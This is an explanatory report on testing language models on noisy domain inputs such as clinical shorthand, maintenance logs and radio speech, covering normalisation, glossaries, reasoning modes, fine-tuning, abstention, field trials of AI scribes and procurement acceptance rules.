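The tests on emergency medicine don't use radio speech. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 transcription models on 480 recordings of the kind of conversation an emergency technician has with a bystander before help arrives. The error rate for a whole conversation was often a poor predictor of the error rate for the symptoms. *EgoEMS* (2025) reports a word error rate of 31% for Gemini 2.5 (2025) on emergency medical scenes, but from only ten samples. *Efficient VoIP Communications through LLM-based Real-Time Speech Reconstruction and Call Prioritization* (2024) uses about 518 emergency calls from a public collection, but only as text. For firefighters, *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments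 with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) cites earlier government tests of how intelligible radio speech is over the noise of a fire.

A limited search found no public test of a current language model on military voice radio, though one may exist. *A Database for Research on Detection and Enhancement of Speech* (2021) cites RATS, a 2012 collection of radio traffic, and a 2016 American government evaluation of whether programs could detect speech, which is much easier than understanding it. The Singapore air force's recordings are closer to what a tester would need, but they are internal and cover air traffic control.

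An armed force could start by having troops read scripted reports over their own radios. As with staged consultations, scripted speech may be easier to transcribe than real speech, so the force would also need a random sample of real radio traffic from exercises.

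## Reducing the errors

A spelling corrector can fix "doctro", but it can't restore a call-sign that the radio cut off. Before choosing a remedy, a tester should therefore collect about a hundred of the model's wrong answers and ask an expert to answer the same questions from the same inputs. If a misspelled or clipped word misled the model but not the expert, the problem is a surface error. If the expert had to know local usage or weigh the rest of the note to choose between meanings, it is ambiguity. If the expert can't answer either, the input has lost the information. (Some errors will fit none of these, because the input was clear and the model simply got it wrong.)

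### Correcting the text first

The usual remedy for surface errors is normalisation, which uses a word list or a language model to rewrite each input in standard form before the main model processes it. A word list takes little compute and is predictable, but it misses anything not on it. A language model can correct unlisted errors, but it can also change the input's meaning.

*Automatic normalization of noisy technical reports with an LLM* (Maarouf and Tanguy, 2025) tested the second method on 1,050 French reports of faults found during Ariane 5 rocket maintenance. The reports average 19 words and are mostly in capitals and without accents. Three small models from 2024 corrected the reports using four prompts. The first prompt described the reports and asked the model to remove the noise without changing the meaning. The second added the purpose of the correction, the third added a list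 of the kinds of noise to fix, and the fourth added two worked examples.

The researchers corrected 15 reports by hand and measured the character error rate of the originals, which is the number of character changes needed to match the corrected text, divided by the length of that text. The rate was 0.43.

| Model | Task only | With purpose | With list of noise | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
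| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The list of noise made by far the biggest difference. Without it, Llama 3 turned "SYNTHESE HSY062 A OFF ATTENDU A ON", which means roughly that HSY062 is off and should be on, into a sentence about a stop expected on board.

Maarouf and Tanguy then checked whether correction helped with the real task, finding and labelling the words that describe a fault, such as "leak" or "missing". They trained two older language programs on the original reports and on the five best corrected versions. Both programs had an F1 score of 0.74 on the originals and between 0.62 and 0.71 on the corrected versions.

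With 292 labelled phrases in the test, the gap between 0.74 and 0.71 could be chance, but all ten scores on corrected text were lower. Some of the loss may come from the method, because a program had to transfer the experts' labels from the original wording to the corrected one. The corrections themselves also caused some of it. One model changed "défectueux" (defective) to "défaut" (defect), and the label changed from "not working" to "out of specification". That edit hardly affects the character error rate.

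Expanding abbreviations is riskier still. Suppose a doctor writes the following after a routine physical examination:

> F/u after PE last week. Feels well.

A program might rewrite it like this:

> Follow-up after pulmonary embolism last week. Feels well.

When software wrongly expands "PE" in a clinical note to "pulmonary embolism", the new sentence looks normal, but the patient now has a record of a blood clot in the lung, and someone may prescribe a blood thinner. If the software keeps the original beside the corrected text, a reader can see that the note said only "PE", and the hospital can redo the correction later with a better program.

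Normalisation adds a processing step to every input, and current models may not need it. Typos and informal spelling rarely changed GPT-5.4's answers in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, and expanding common abbreviations barely helped the models that Kumar and colleagues tested on aircraft logs. A tester should score the final task with the raw text, the normalised text and both together, and keep normalisation only if it improves the score.

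### Glossaries and retrieved examples

A model can interpret an abbreviation correctly only if the right meaning is in its training data or its prompt. One remedy is a local glossary. Two experts go through the abbreviations in the sample and write down every meaning the site uses, with an example of each. When an input arrives, the software looks up the terms in it and adds only their entries to the prompt. For "PT", the entry might list patient, physical therapy and prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots.

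Borrowing another site's glossary would save the experts' time, but it can cause more errors than having no glossary. If a neurology clinic borrows a heart hospital's glossary that defines "MS" only as mitral stenosis, and 99% of the clinic's uses mean multiple sclerosis, a model that follows the glossary will be wrong 99% of the time. Without it, the model would probably have been right most of the time. Listing both meanings is safer, but the glossary should also state which is more common at the clinic. No study appears to have measured how much harm borrowed glossaries do. A site can check a borrowed glossary against 50 of its own uses of each risky abbreviation.

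Retrieval can also supply whole examples. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, November 2025) tested this on detecting errors in clinical texts. Of the 925 test texts, 597 came from medical exam scenarios and 328 from real notes. About half of the 925 contained one planted mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis. The software converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the ten most similar texts in a training collection and added them to the prompt with their correct answers. The comparison prompts contained either no examples or ten random ones.

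| GPT-4.1 (2025) | No examples | Ten random | Ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the text had an error | 68.1% | 71.2% | 72.9% |
| Also identified the right sentence | 65.7% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| False alarms on correct texts | 27.7% | 24.4% | 21.1% |

All nine models judged more texts correctly with retrieved examples than with random ones, by between 0.3 and 3.4 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, almost all of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that it flagged 320 of the 475 texts with errors when given random examples and 319 when given retrieved ones, while its false alarms fell from about 110 to 95. It also became slightly better at identifying which sentence contained the error.

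Ahmed and colleagues also say that retrieval helped with shorthand, because the retrieved cases often used similar abbreviations. They illustrate this but don't measure it, and they don't compare random and retrieved examples separately on the real notes, where most of the shorthand would be. All the examples available for retrieval came from the exam scenarios and none from the hospital whose notes were in the test, so a hospital that retrieved its own past notes might gain more.

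Retrieval here used only 11% more tokens than ten random examples, and each case took an average of 1.6 seconds. Preparing examples with correct answers and keeping them up to date usually takes more effort than running the retrieval.

However, adding text to a prompt does not always help. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, Qwen3-32B (2025) was 96% accurate when given the relevant passage, but 87% to 89% accurate in two conditions with distracting material. Pasting a glossary of 2,000 terms into every prompt could similarly lower accuracy.

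### Step-by-step reasoning

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (September 2025), Wu, Xie and colleagues reported that asking a model to work through a problem before answering often makes results worse, even though it seems a natural way to deal with ambiguity. A model could, for example, notice the murmur in a note and then reconsider what "MS" means. The researchers ran 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. Each model answered once directly and once after an instruction to solve the task step by step.

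The instruction lowered the average score of 82 models. GPT-4o (2024) fell from 44.2 to 40.7 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) from 44.8 to 43.3. Scores tended to fall more for weaker models, and the drops were larger where the reasoning was longer. Numbers, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count) were more common in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This fits the idea that models make mistakes with shorthand as they reason, but tasks full of measurements may simply be harder.

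Formatting may explain some of the loss. For one analysis, the researchers kept only the models that gave a usable answer more than 90% of the time after reasoning, so some models evidently fell below that rate.

The study tested a prompt instruction to reason step by step, whereas newer models have a built-in reasoning mode that their developers trained. The study's results suggest that this mode helps. Without the step-by-step instruction, Qwen3-8B (2025) scored 33.9 with the mode off and 40.0 with it on. The mode also helped at five other sizes of Qwen3, with gains of about 2 to 6 points across all six. Adding the instruction to a model that was already reasoning lowered its score.

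Results from studies of newer models conflict. Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, had three models from 2026 write clinical notes with and without built-in reasoning, working from 326 transcribed consultations, most of them synthetic. The score averages seven measures of similarity to a reference note.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 |
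| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 |

Only GPT-5.4's score fell much with reasoning on. Two language models acting as judges also rated its notes about one point lower out of five, though no clinician rated the notes. The confidence interval for GPT-5.4's score was four times as wide with reasoning on, which suggests that some notes failed badly while others were fine. One possible cause is that the reasoning used up the space allowed for the answer, in which case a longer limit might fix the problem.

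*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) on clinicians' questions about real patient records. With its reasoning mode off, the model correctly answered 30.6% of the questions that needed one fact and 17.6% of those that needed a synthesis of four or more sources. Turning reasoning on did not significantly reduce this decline. Basu gave the model only about the first 8,000 characters of each record, which may be one reason the scores were so low.

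Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, found that open models with reasoning did better than those without in six of seven tasks on real Chinese reports. But they compared 18 models with 6 different ones, so something other than reasoning may explain the difference. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, an explicit instruction significantly improved general models' detection of complications after surgery, but made little difference to models that already reasoned.

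These conflicts may arise because reasoning helps when a model has to work something out and hurts when it only has to report what is in the text. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) provides some support for this. Making MedGemma 27B (2025) reason at length raised its accuracy on medical questions from 58.1% to 80.1% when it had no source to consult. When models had the abstract containing the answer, long reasoning lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. The questions were cleanly written, so the pattern may differ for shorthand.

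Wu and colleagues' finding is therefore a good reason not to add "think step by step" to a prompt without testing it, but it doesn't show that built-in reasoning is harmful. A tester should run the same cases with built-in reasoning on and off, and time both. On German tumour diagnoses, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) found that reasoning generally did not make Qwen3 models more accurate and took more than 100 times as long, between 8 and 37 seconds per question.

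### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model a trade's vocabulary and the form its answers should take. An organisation collects inputs, labels them with correct answers, trains the model on most of them and keeps the rest for testing. Labelling is often the main cost. At the pace of the experts who labelled *MaintIE*, 1,000 short maintenance entries would take about 43 hours to label. The organisation may have to repeat the training when its terms change or when it moves to a newer model.

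Published results on fine-tuning are mixed. It raised scores on aircraft logs in the Hitachi study and on defence questions in *SALUTE*, and the tumour study reports that it improved coding. EdgeRunner's developers claim that it brought a small model level with GPT-5. But the medical model that Keng and Sun tested was worse than its general counterpart at identifying jargon, and several medical models did far worse than their base models on the measurements in ClinicNumRobBench.

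Part of the explanation may be how closely the training resembles the test. The aircraft and tumour models were trained on the same task they were tested on, while the medical models in the other two studies were trained on broad medical material and then tested on a narrow task with its own format. Training can also damage a model's existing skills. For example, the Qwen3 models no longer used their reasoning mode after fine-tuning on tumour codes.

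How a test runs the models also affects their scores. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula compared Google's MedGemma with the Gemma 3 models it was built from. MedGemma was 4.6 points more accurate when both answered directly, and 15.7 points more accurate when each reasoned through a question five times and gave its most common answer. These were multiple-choice questions, so the gain may not carry over to patients' notes.

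A buyer should ask for results from the fine-tuned model and its own base model on the same items, with the same prompt, examples, glossary and reasoning setting. The items should be the buyer's own, and the seller should not have seen them. Suppose the results on 400 pump entries are as follows:

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model, task instructions only | 312 (78%) |
| Base model with ten examples and a glossary | 344 (86%) |
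| Fine-tuned model with the same examples and glossary | 352 (88%) |

A seller could truthfully advertise an improvement from 78% to 88%, even though 32 of the 40 extra correct answers came from the examples and glossary, which the buyer could add without buying anything. If fine-tuning fixed 20 entries and broke 12, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the remaining two points could be due to chance. The buyer should also run a current general model on the same entries, since it may beat both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

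### Preventing lost information

The best way to avoid losing information is to capture it properly in the first place. For speech, that may mean a microphone close to each speaker or a quieter room, since other people's voices did the most damage in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. For a pump log, the operator could scan a code on the pump instead of typing its number, and choose units from a menu.

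Forms don't guarantee correct data. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a program that filled in forms from notes on radiotherapy patients. About 7.5% of the values that staff had routinely entered in the database did not match the correct data. The researchers suggest that time pressure and unclear notes were partly to blame. A compulsory field can cause more errors if the person doesn't know the answer, so the form should offer "unknown" as a choice.

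If the person who supplied the input is still available, the software can ask them to clarify it. The question should be specific, such as "Did the pain start two hours ago or two days ago?", and the record should show that the answer was added later. Too many questions will annoy people, who may then click through without reading. A tester can remove one essential fact from each of 100 complete inputs and count how often the model asks for it. Running the complete versions too shows how often the model asks for a fact that is already in the input.

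### Requiring a quotation

A system can also require the model to quote the input exactly for each important value, as in the scribe experiment by Jiang and colleagues. This can't catch errors already in the input.

*Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) describes a way to train models to cite their evidence. GPT-5 (2025) wrote fictional neurology letters, picked out the passages about seizures and explained how it calculated the seizure frequency from them. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on these explanations so that clinicians can check the models' answers against the letters.

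A quotation can be genuine and still not support the answer. For example, a model could quote "before treatment she had four seizures a month" exactly from a letter and wrongly report four a month as the current rate. Someone should therefore read a sample of the quotations and judge whether each one supports the value beside it. A model's explanation is weaker evidence than a quotation because, as Wu and colleagues note, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

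### Abstention and its cost

When a fact is missing and nobody can supply it at once, the model should abstain. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, the study of heart registries, used a standing instruction to answer when confident and decline when not. It counted refusals separately from wrong answers, which a test must do to reward caution. Because a model's confidence can be unreliable, another option is to decline whenever a required quotation is missing or repeated runs disagree.

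Writing out the steps might also encourage abstention. On 22 of Basu's questions, it reduced invented answers from 13 to 10 and raised omissions from 3 to 5. With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Abstention moves work to people. Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. After the tester sets it to abstain on the 100 cases it is least sure of, it gets only 20 wrong:

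| | Answers everything | Abstains on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 1,000 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Error rate among answers | 5% | 2.2% |
| Cases for staff to review | 0 | 100 |

Of the 100 cases that go to staff, the model would have got 30 wrong and 70 right, so staff review 3.3 cases for each error avoided. At three minutes a case, that is five hours of work, or ten minutes per error. This is probably worthwhile if the errors are wrong doses, but not if they are misspelled street names. If the model had abstained on 100 random cases instead, it would have avoided only about five errors, so it is fairly good at choosing which cases to decline.

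Staff make mistakes too. If they get 5% of the 100 cases wrong, the total rises from 20 errors to 25. They also need more than the model had, such as the recording, the original page or a way to reach the writer. If they see only the same garbled text, they will guess or leave the case unresolved.

The more cases a model declines, the fewer errors each further abstention usually removes. If the model declined another 100 cases and its errors fell from 20 to 14, staff would review almost 17 cases per error avoided. The tester should choose the cut-off for abstaining on one set of cases and confirm it on another, because a cut-off tuned to one set tends to perform better on that set than in use.

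The tester should also report abstentions for each stratum. If the night-shift contractors wrote 50 of the 1,000 entries and the model declines 40 of those, it processes only a fifth of their entries.

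## Field trials, acceptance and monitoring

A laboratory test uses a fixed set of inputs and scores only the model's answers. In real use, the inputs change from week to week, people adapt their work to the software, and someone has to notice when an answer is wrong. A field trial shows how much these things matter.

Field testing usually starts with silent running, in which the model processes live inputs but nobody acts on its answers. A supervised pilot follows, in which a small group of users sees the answers and checks every one. A staged release then adds sites or groups of users one at a time, and monitoring continues for as long as the system runs.

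None of the military and infrastructure studies in the earlier sections reports accuracy from a field trial. Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, surveyed the literature and found a significant gap in research on testing complete systems and on testing after deployment. All the detailed results below come from clinics.

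### Silent running in Nairobi

Silent running is fairly cheap, and the model's mistakes can't hurt anyone because staff don't see its answers. A water company could feed every new pump entry to the model for six weeks, store the answers and have experts score a random sample from each stratum. This would show how accurate the model is on the real mixture of shorthand and missing details, but not how people would react to its answers.

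Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used silent running to study those reactions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its tool, AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o (2024) to check a clinician's notes during a visit. When the clinician finishes typing in an important field, the tool returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but may overrule. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic saw the signals, while the tool ran silently for the others.

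In the first month, clinicians who saw the red warnings left them unresolved in only slightly fewer visits than clinicians who did not see them. Clinicians resolve some problems anyway as they complete a note, so without the second group for comparison, Penda might have credited the tool with those corrections. Penda's staff reviewed the red warnings and found them generally good, so clinicians were ignoring sound advice. Managers then coached the clinicians and showed each one how they compared with colleagues, and the share of unresolved warnings fell substantially.

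Live use also exposed two problems that a test on stored notes would have missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its answers often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers rewrote the software to respond in under three seconds on average. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine.

### Better decisions and patients' health

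To measure the effect on care, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

The physicians saw only the written record, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. GPT-4.1 (2025) also rated the visits and found larger reductions, of 19% and 22%, which is another reason to check a model's judgments against those of experts. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study, selected the physicians and helped to write the paper.

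A later randomised trial measured patients' health directly. According to ReachMD, it covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. It also used GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026). Clinicians with the tool made better decisions and kept better notes, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group. The difference, about ten patients, was not statistically significant.

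The trial had so few failures that it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest improvement in a setting like this would take more than 100,000 patients. Most organisations can't run a trial of that size, so they will have to judge a system mainly by its errors and how staff respond to them.

### A supervised pilot at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an unnamed AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues report in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that the physicians rated 356 of these drafts for four kinds of error and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it.

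| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something important left out | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real content misreported or misattributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one serious error, and some had more than one. The other 94.7% had none by this definition. These figures replace the 2.5% and "over 80%" reported in an earlier preprint by Taylor and colleagues. One serious error was an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. A milder one reported the results of an electrocardiogram as those of an echocardiogram, a different heart test with a similar name.

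The sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8% for the share of drafts with a serious error. If the rate was 5.3% across the whole pilot, about 400 drafts had one. The counts also seem to leave out errors that scored 0, though a patient might consider some of them harmful, such as advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave.

The physicians were volunteers who rated drafts of their own consultations from memory, usually on the same day, so they could have overlooked anything that both they and the scribe had missed. Comparing the drafts with recordings would have caught more errors.

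The pilot also shows how hard it is to keep people reviewing. Each physician was supposed to rate 20 drafts, for a total of 620, but they completed only 57% of the ratings, despite repeated reminders and a form that took a median of 38 seconds to fill in.

In the 960 notes with editing data, physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 15% of the notes untouched. They may have read the untouched notes and found them correct, since 68% of the rated drafts had no recorded error, but they may also have left some unread. Taylor and colleagues did not check the signed notes, so the pilot can't show how many serious errors reached patients' records.

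### Errors that patients found

Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) includes several accounts from patients who noticed mistakes that a health professional had missed. One patient spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary because they worked in healthcare.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes more of the watchdog's cases. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name. Another recorded that a doctor had advised a patient to keep taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. A third dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient received a false report of the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. "Null" is an unusual way to report a negative result, and a test that included only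 ordinary negations such as "no" and "don't" would not have covered it.

Healthwatch England received 44 stories from people who chose to send them, so the stories cannot show how often AI scribes make mistakes. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do. The stories are more useful for finding kinds of error to test for.

Patients also can't be relied on to catch errors in a scribe's notes. In the watchdog's April 2026 survey of 4,039 adults, nearly 90% of those who'd had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments probably didn't involve one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes.

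### A weak acceptance test in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that a test can find serious errors without affecting which products pass. To compile a list of approved AI scribes that clinicians could buy, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

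All 20 approved products made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These mistakes had little influence because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. A bidder needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

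Two recordings were also far too few. A scribe that makes a serious error in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance (0.7²) of producing two notes without one. The evaluators also didn't watch the bidders produce their notes. Bidders had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If 40% of a scribe's notes had an error, five attempts would give it a 99% chance of producing at least one without an error.

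In its formal reply, Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, saying the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. According to Mondaq, the procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, told reporters that the errors came from the testing phase and that doctors oversee every aspect of the software's use. Officials also said they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes.

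The evaluators did see drafts, as the minister says, and a doctor should correct those, but the testing phase was meant to decide which products to approve. The auditors also found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note. The lack of reported harm is only weakly reassuring, because a wrong drug name in a record can go unnoticed for a long time. C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the government says it has acted on some of the recommendations, and that the auditors will follow up after two and five years.

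### An acceptance rule with numbers

An acceptance rule should set separate limits, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a failure on another. The organisation should write it down before it sees any results. Suppose the water company receives 10,000 pump entries a month, 500 of them from contractors on the night shift. It might adopt the following rule:

| What the company measures | Limit |
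|---|---|
| Severe errors, such as naming the wrong pump | No more than 2 in 630 live entries, in every stratum |
| Loss of accuracy from clean to noisy inputs | 95% confidence interval entirely below 5 percentage points |
| Entries that the model passes to staff | 8% overall and 20% in any stratum |

#### Severe errors

Two errors in 630 entries put the upper limit for the true error rate at about 1%. No errors in 300 entries would give the same limit, but a good model with a true error rate of 0.2% would fail that smaller test 45% of the time, compared with 13% for the larger one. The contractors need more than five weeks to write 630 entries, so silent running has to last at least that long.

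A limit of 1% may be tolerable if technicians always check the number on the pump before they isolate it. If they don't, the company might need a limit of 0.1% and at least 3,000 entries per stratum.

#### Loss from noise

The company can measure the loss with a paired test, counting each abstention as a failure so that a model can't pass by declining every messy entry. In the earlier example of 400 pairs, accuracy fell by 4 points, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 6.7. That model would fail because the true loss could be more than 5 points. To pass a test of this size, a model could typically lose no more than about 2 points.

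This limit is no substitute for the first one. A model that reads clean and noisy entries equally badly loses nothing.

#### Review by staff

If planners can spend 50 hours a month on reviews and each entry takes three minutes, they can review 1,000 entries. If they use 200 of those reviews for random checks of the model's answers, 800 remain for the entries it passes to them, which is 8% of the workload. The separate 20% limit prevents the model from meeting the overall target while declining most of the contractors' entries.

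The company should base these numbers on how many reviews staff complete during the pilot, not on how many they promise. If staff completed only 57% of the planned reviews, as the physicians at UC Davis did, they would review 570 entries. The random checks would take up 200 of those, so the model could send them only 3.7% of entries.

When staff check every answer, as clinicians should with a scribe's drafts, the limit on severe errors should apply to the finished record. If 5.3% of drafts contained a serious error, clinicians would have to catch 81% of those errors to bring the rate in signed notes down to 1%. A hospital can measure that final rate by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

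The company can also use the results to decide the order of release. If the model passes on the day staff's entries but fails on the contractors', the company can use it for the day staff's entries first and leave the contractors' entries to the planners.

### What official and institutional guidance asks for

Guidance for buyers mostly describes what to test, without setting limits like these. In a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the example of an agency that wants to buy small drones to search disaster sites. Operators would usually speak their commands, and software would turn the speech into text for a language model in the drone. The agency knows nothing about how the model was built and can test it only once, before a large purchase.

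The paper recommends testing the drone with abbreviations, uncommon jargon, likely misspellings, extra spaces and different dialects. If a command is ambiguous or risky, the drone should reject it or ask for clarification. The agency should also check that the model responds fast enough. The water company's rule has no time limit, and Penda's experience suggests that it should have one.

CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* calls for tests in degraded conditions that imitate the stress of operations, and for shared standards across armed forces, laboratories and vendors. It also calls for studies comparing the same task with and without AI. The water company's rule includes no such comparison, so a model could pass even if planners working alone made fewer errors. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's AI office has published detailed test guidelines, but no active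 collection of tests based on military work to accompany them.

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that organisations measure performance in conditions similar to those of use. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. Neither document sets a maximum error rate for misread shorthand, so the organisation has to choose one. A buyer in the EU should check whether a system counts as high-risk and when the Act's requirement starts to apply to it.

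A product on an official register hasn't necessarily been independently tested either. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) reports that the 19 suppliers on NHS England's first list of scribes had certified themselves. Accounts of the legal position in England conflict. The Auditor General of Ontario says that NHS guidance from April 2025 tells organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, while Stanciuc reports that the UK regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier for evidence of its registration and test results.

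### Monitoring and retesting

A model that passes can become less accurate when its inputs change or when the supplier updates it. Biro, Pines and colleagues recommend recording which version of an AI scribe is in use and testing it again after deployment, in *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption*. They acknowledge that most US healthcare organisations may be unable to run such tests and may have to rely on results from vendors and academic centres. Two of the five authors work for a company that sells scribes.

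#### Regular checks

Two or more severe errors among the planners' 200 random checks in a month are a reasonable trigger for a retest. If the severe error rate is 0.2%, this will happen by chance in about 6% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, it will happen in about 91% of months. A simple random sample would contain only about ten of the contractors' entries, so the company should draw perhaps half of the sample from them.

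Editing data can reveal problems earlier. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited notes and notes that nobody edited. If the share of unedited notes rises from 15% to 40%, the scribe may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading the notes. Comparing some of those notes with the recordings would show which. Patients can also report errors if they know that a scribe was used and whom to contact, as Healthwatch England recommends.

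#### New abbreviations and sites

Software can list the words and abbreviations in each week's entries that were not in the test sample. Someone who knows the equipment can then add the new terms to the glossary and check how the model interprets them.

The list won't show when a familiar abbreviation has a new meaning. If the company takes over a sewage works where "PS" means "primary sludge", a model that has learned it as "pumping station" may misread the entries even though they contain no unfamiliar words. A new site should therefore count as a new stratum and start with silent running, even if the model has worked well elsewhere for years.

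#### Model updates

An update can fix some answers and break others, so the company should run the old and new versions on the same private test set and compare their answers case by case. Changes to the prompt, the glossary or the transcription program need the same test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a department that retrains its model every six months. They recommend checking accuracy on both old and new data sources each time, because a gain on the new sources could hide a loss on the old ones.

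The company could agree on these triggers in advance:

| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model, prompt, glossary or transcription program | Test the new version before switching to it |
| The site, the writers' trade or the recording device | Run the model silently on the new inputs and apply the full acceptance rule |
| The share of unfamiliar words has doubled | Have experts check 50 entries that contain them |
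| Two or more severe errors in a month's random checks | Return the affected stratum to staff and retest |
| Staff complete fewer reviews than planned | Reduce the number of entries the model handles |

The contract should require the supplier to announce updates and keep the old version available until the company has finished testing. Some suppliers may not agree to this, or may change the software without notice. To help detect unannounced updates, the company could run the same few dozen entries every night and check whether an unusual number of answers have changed.
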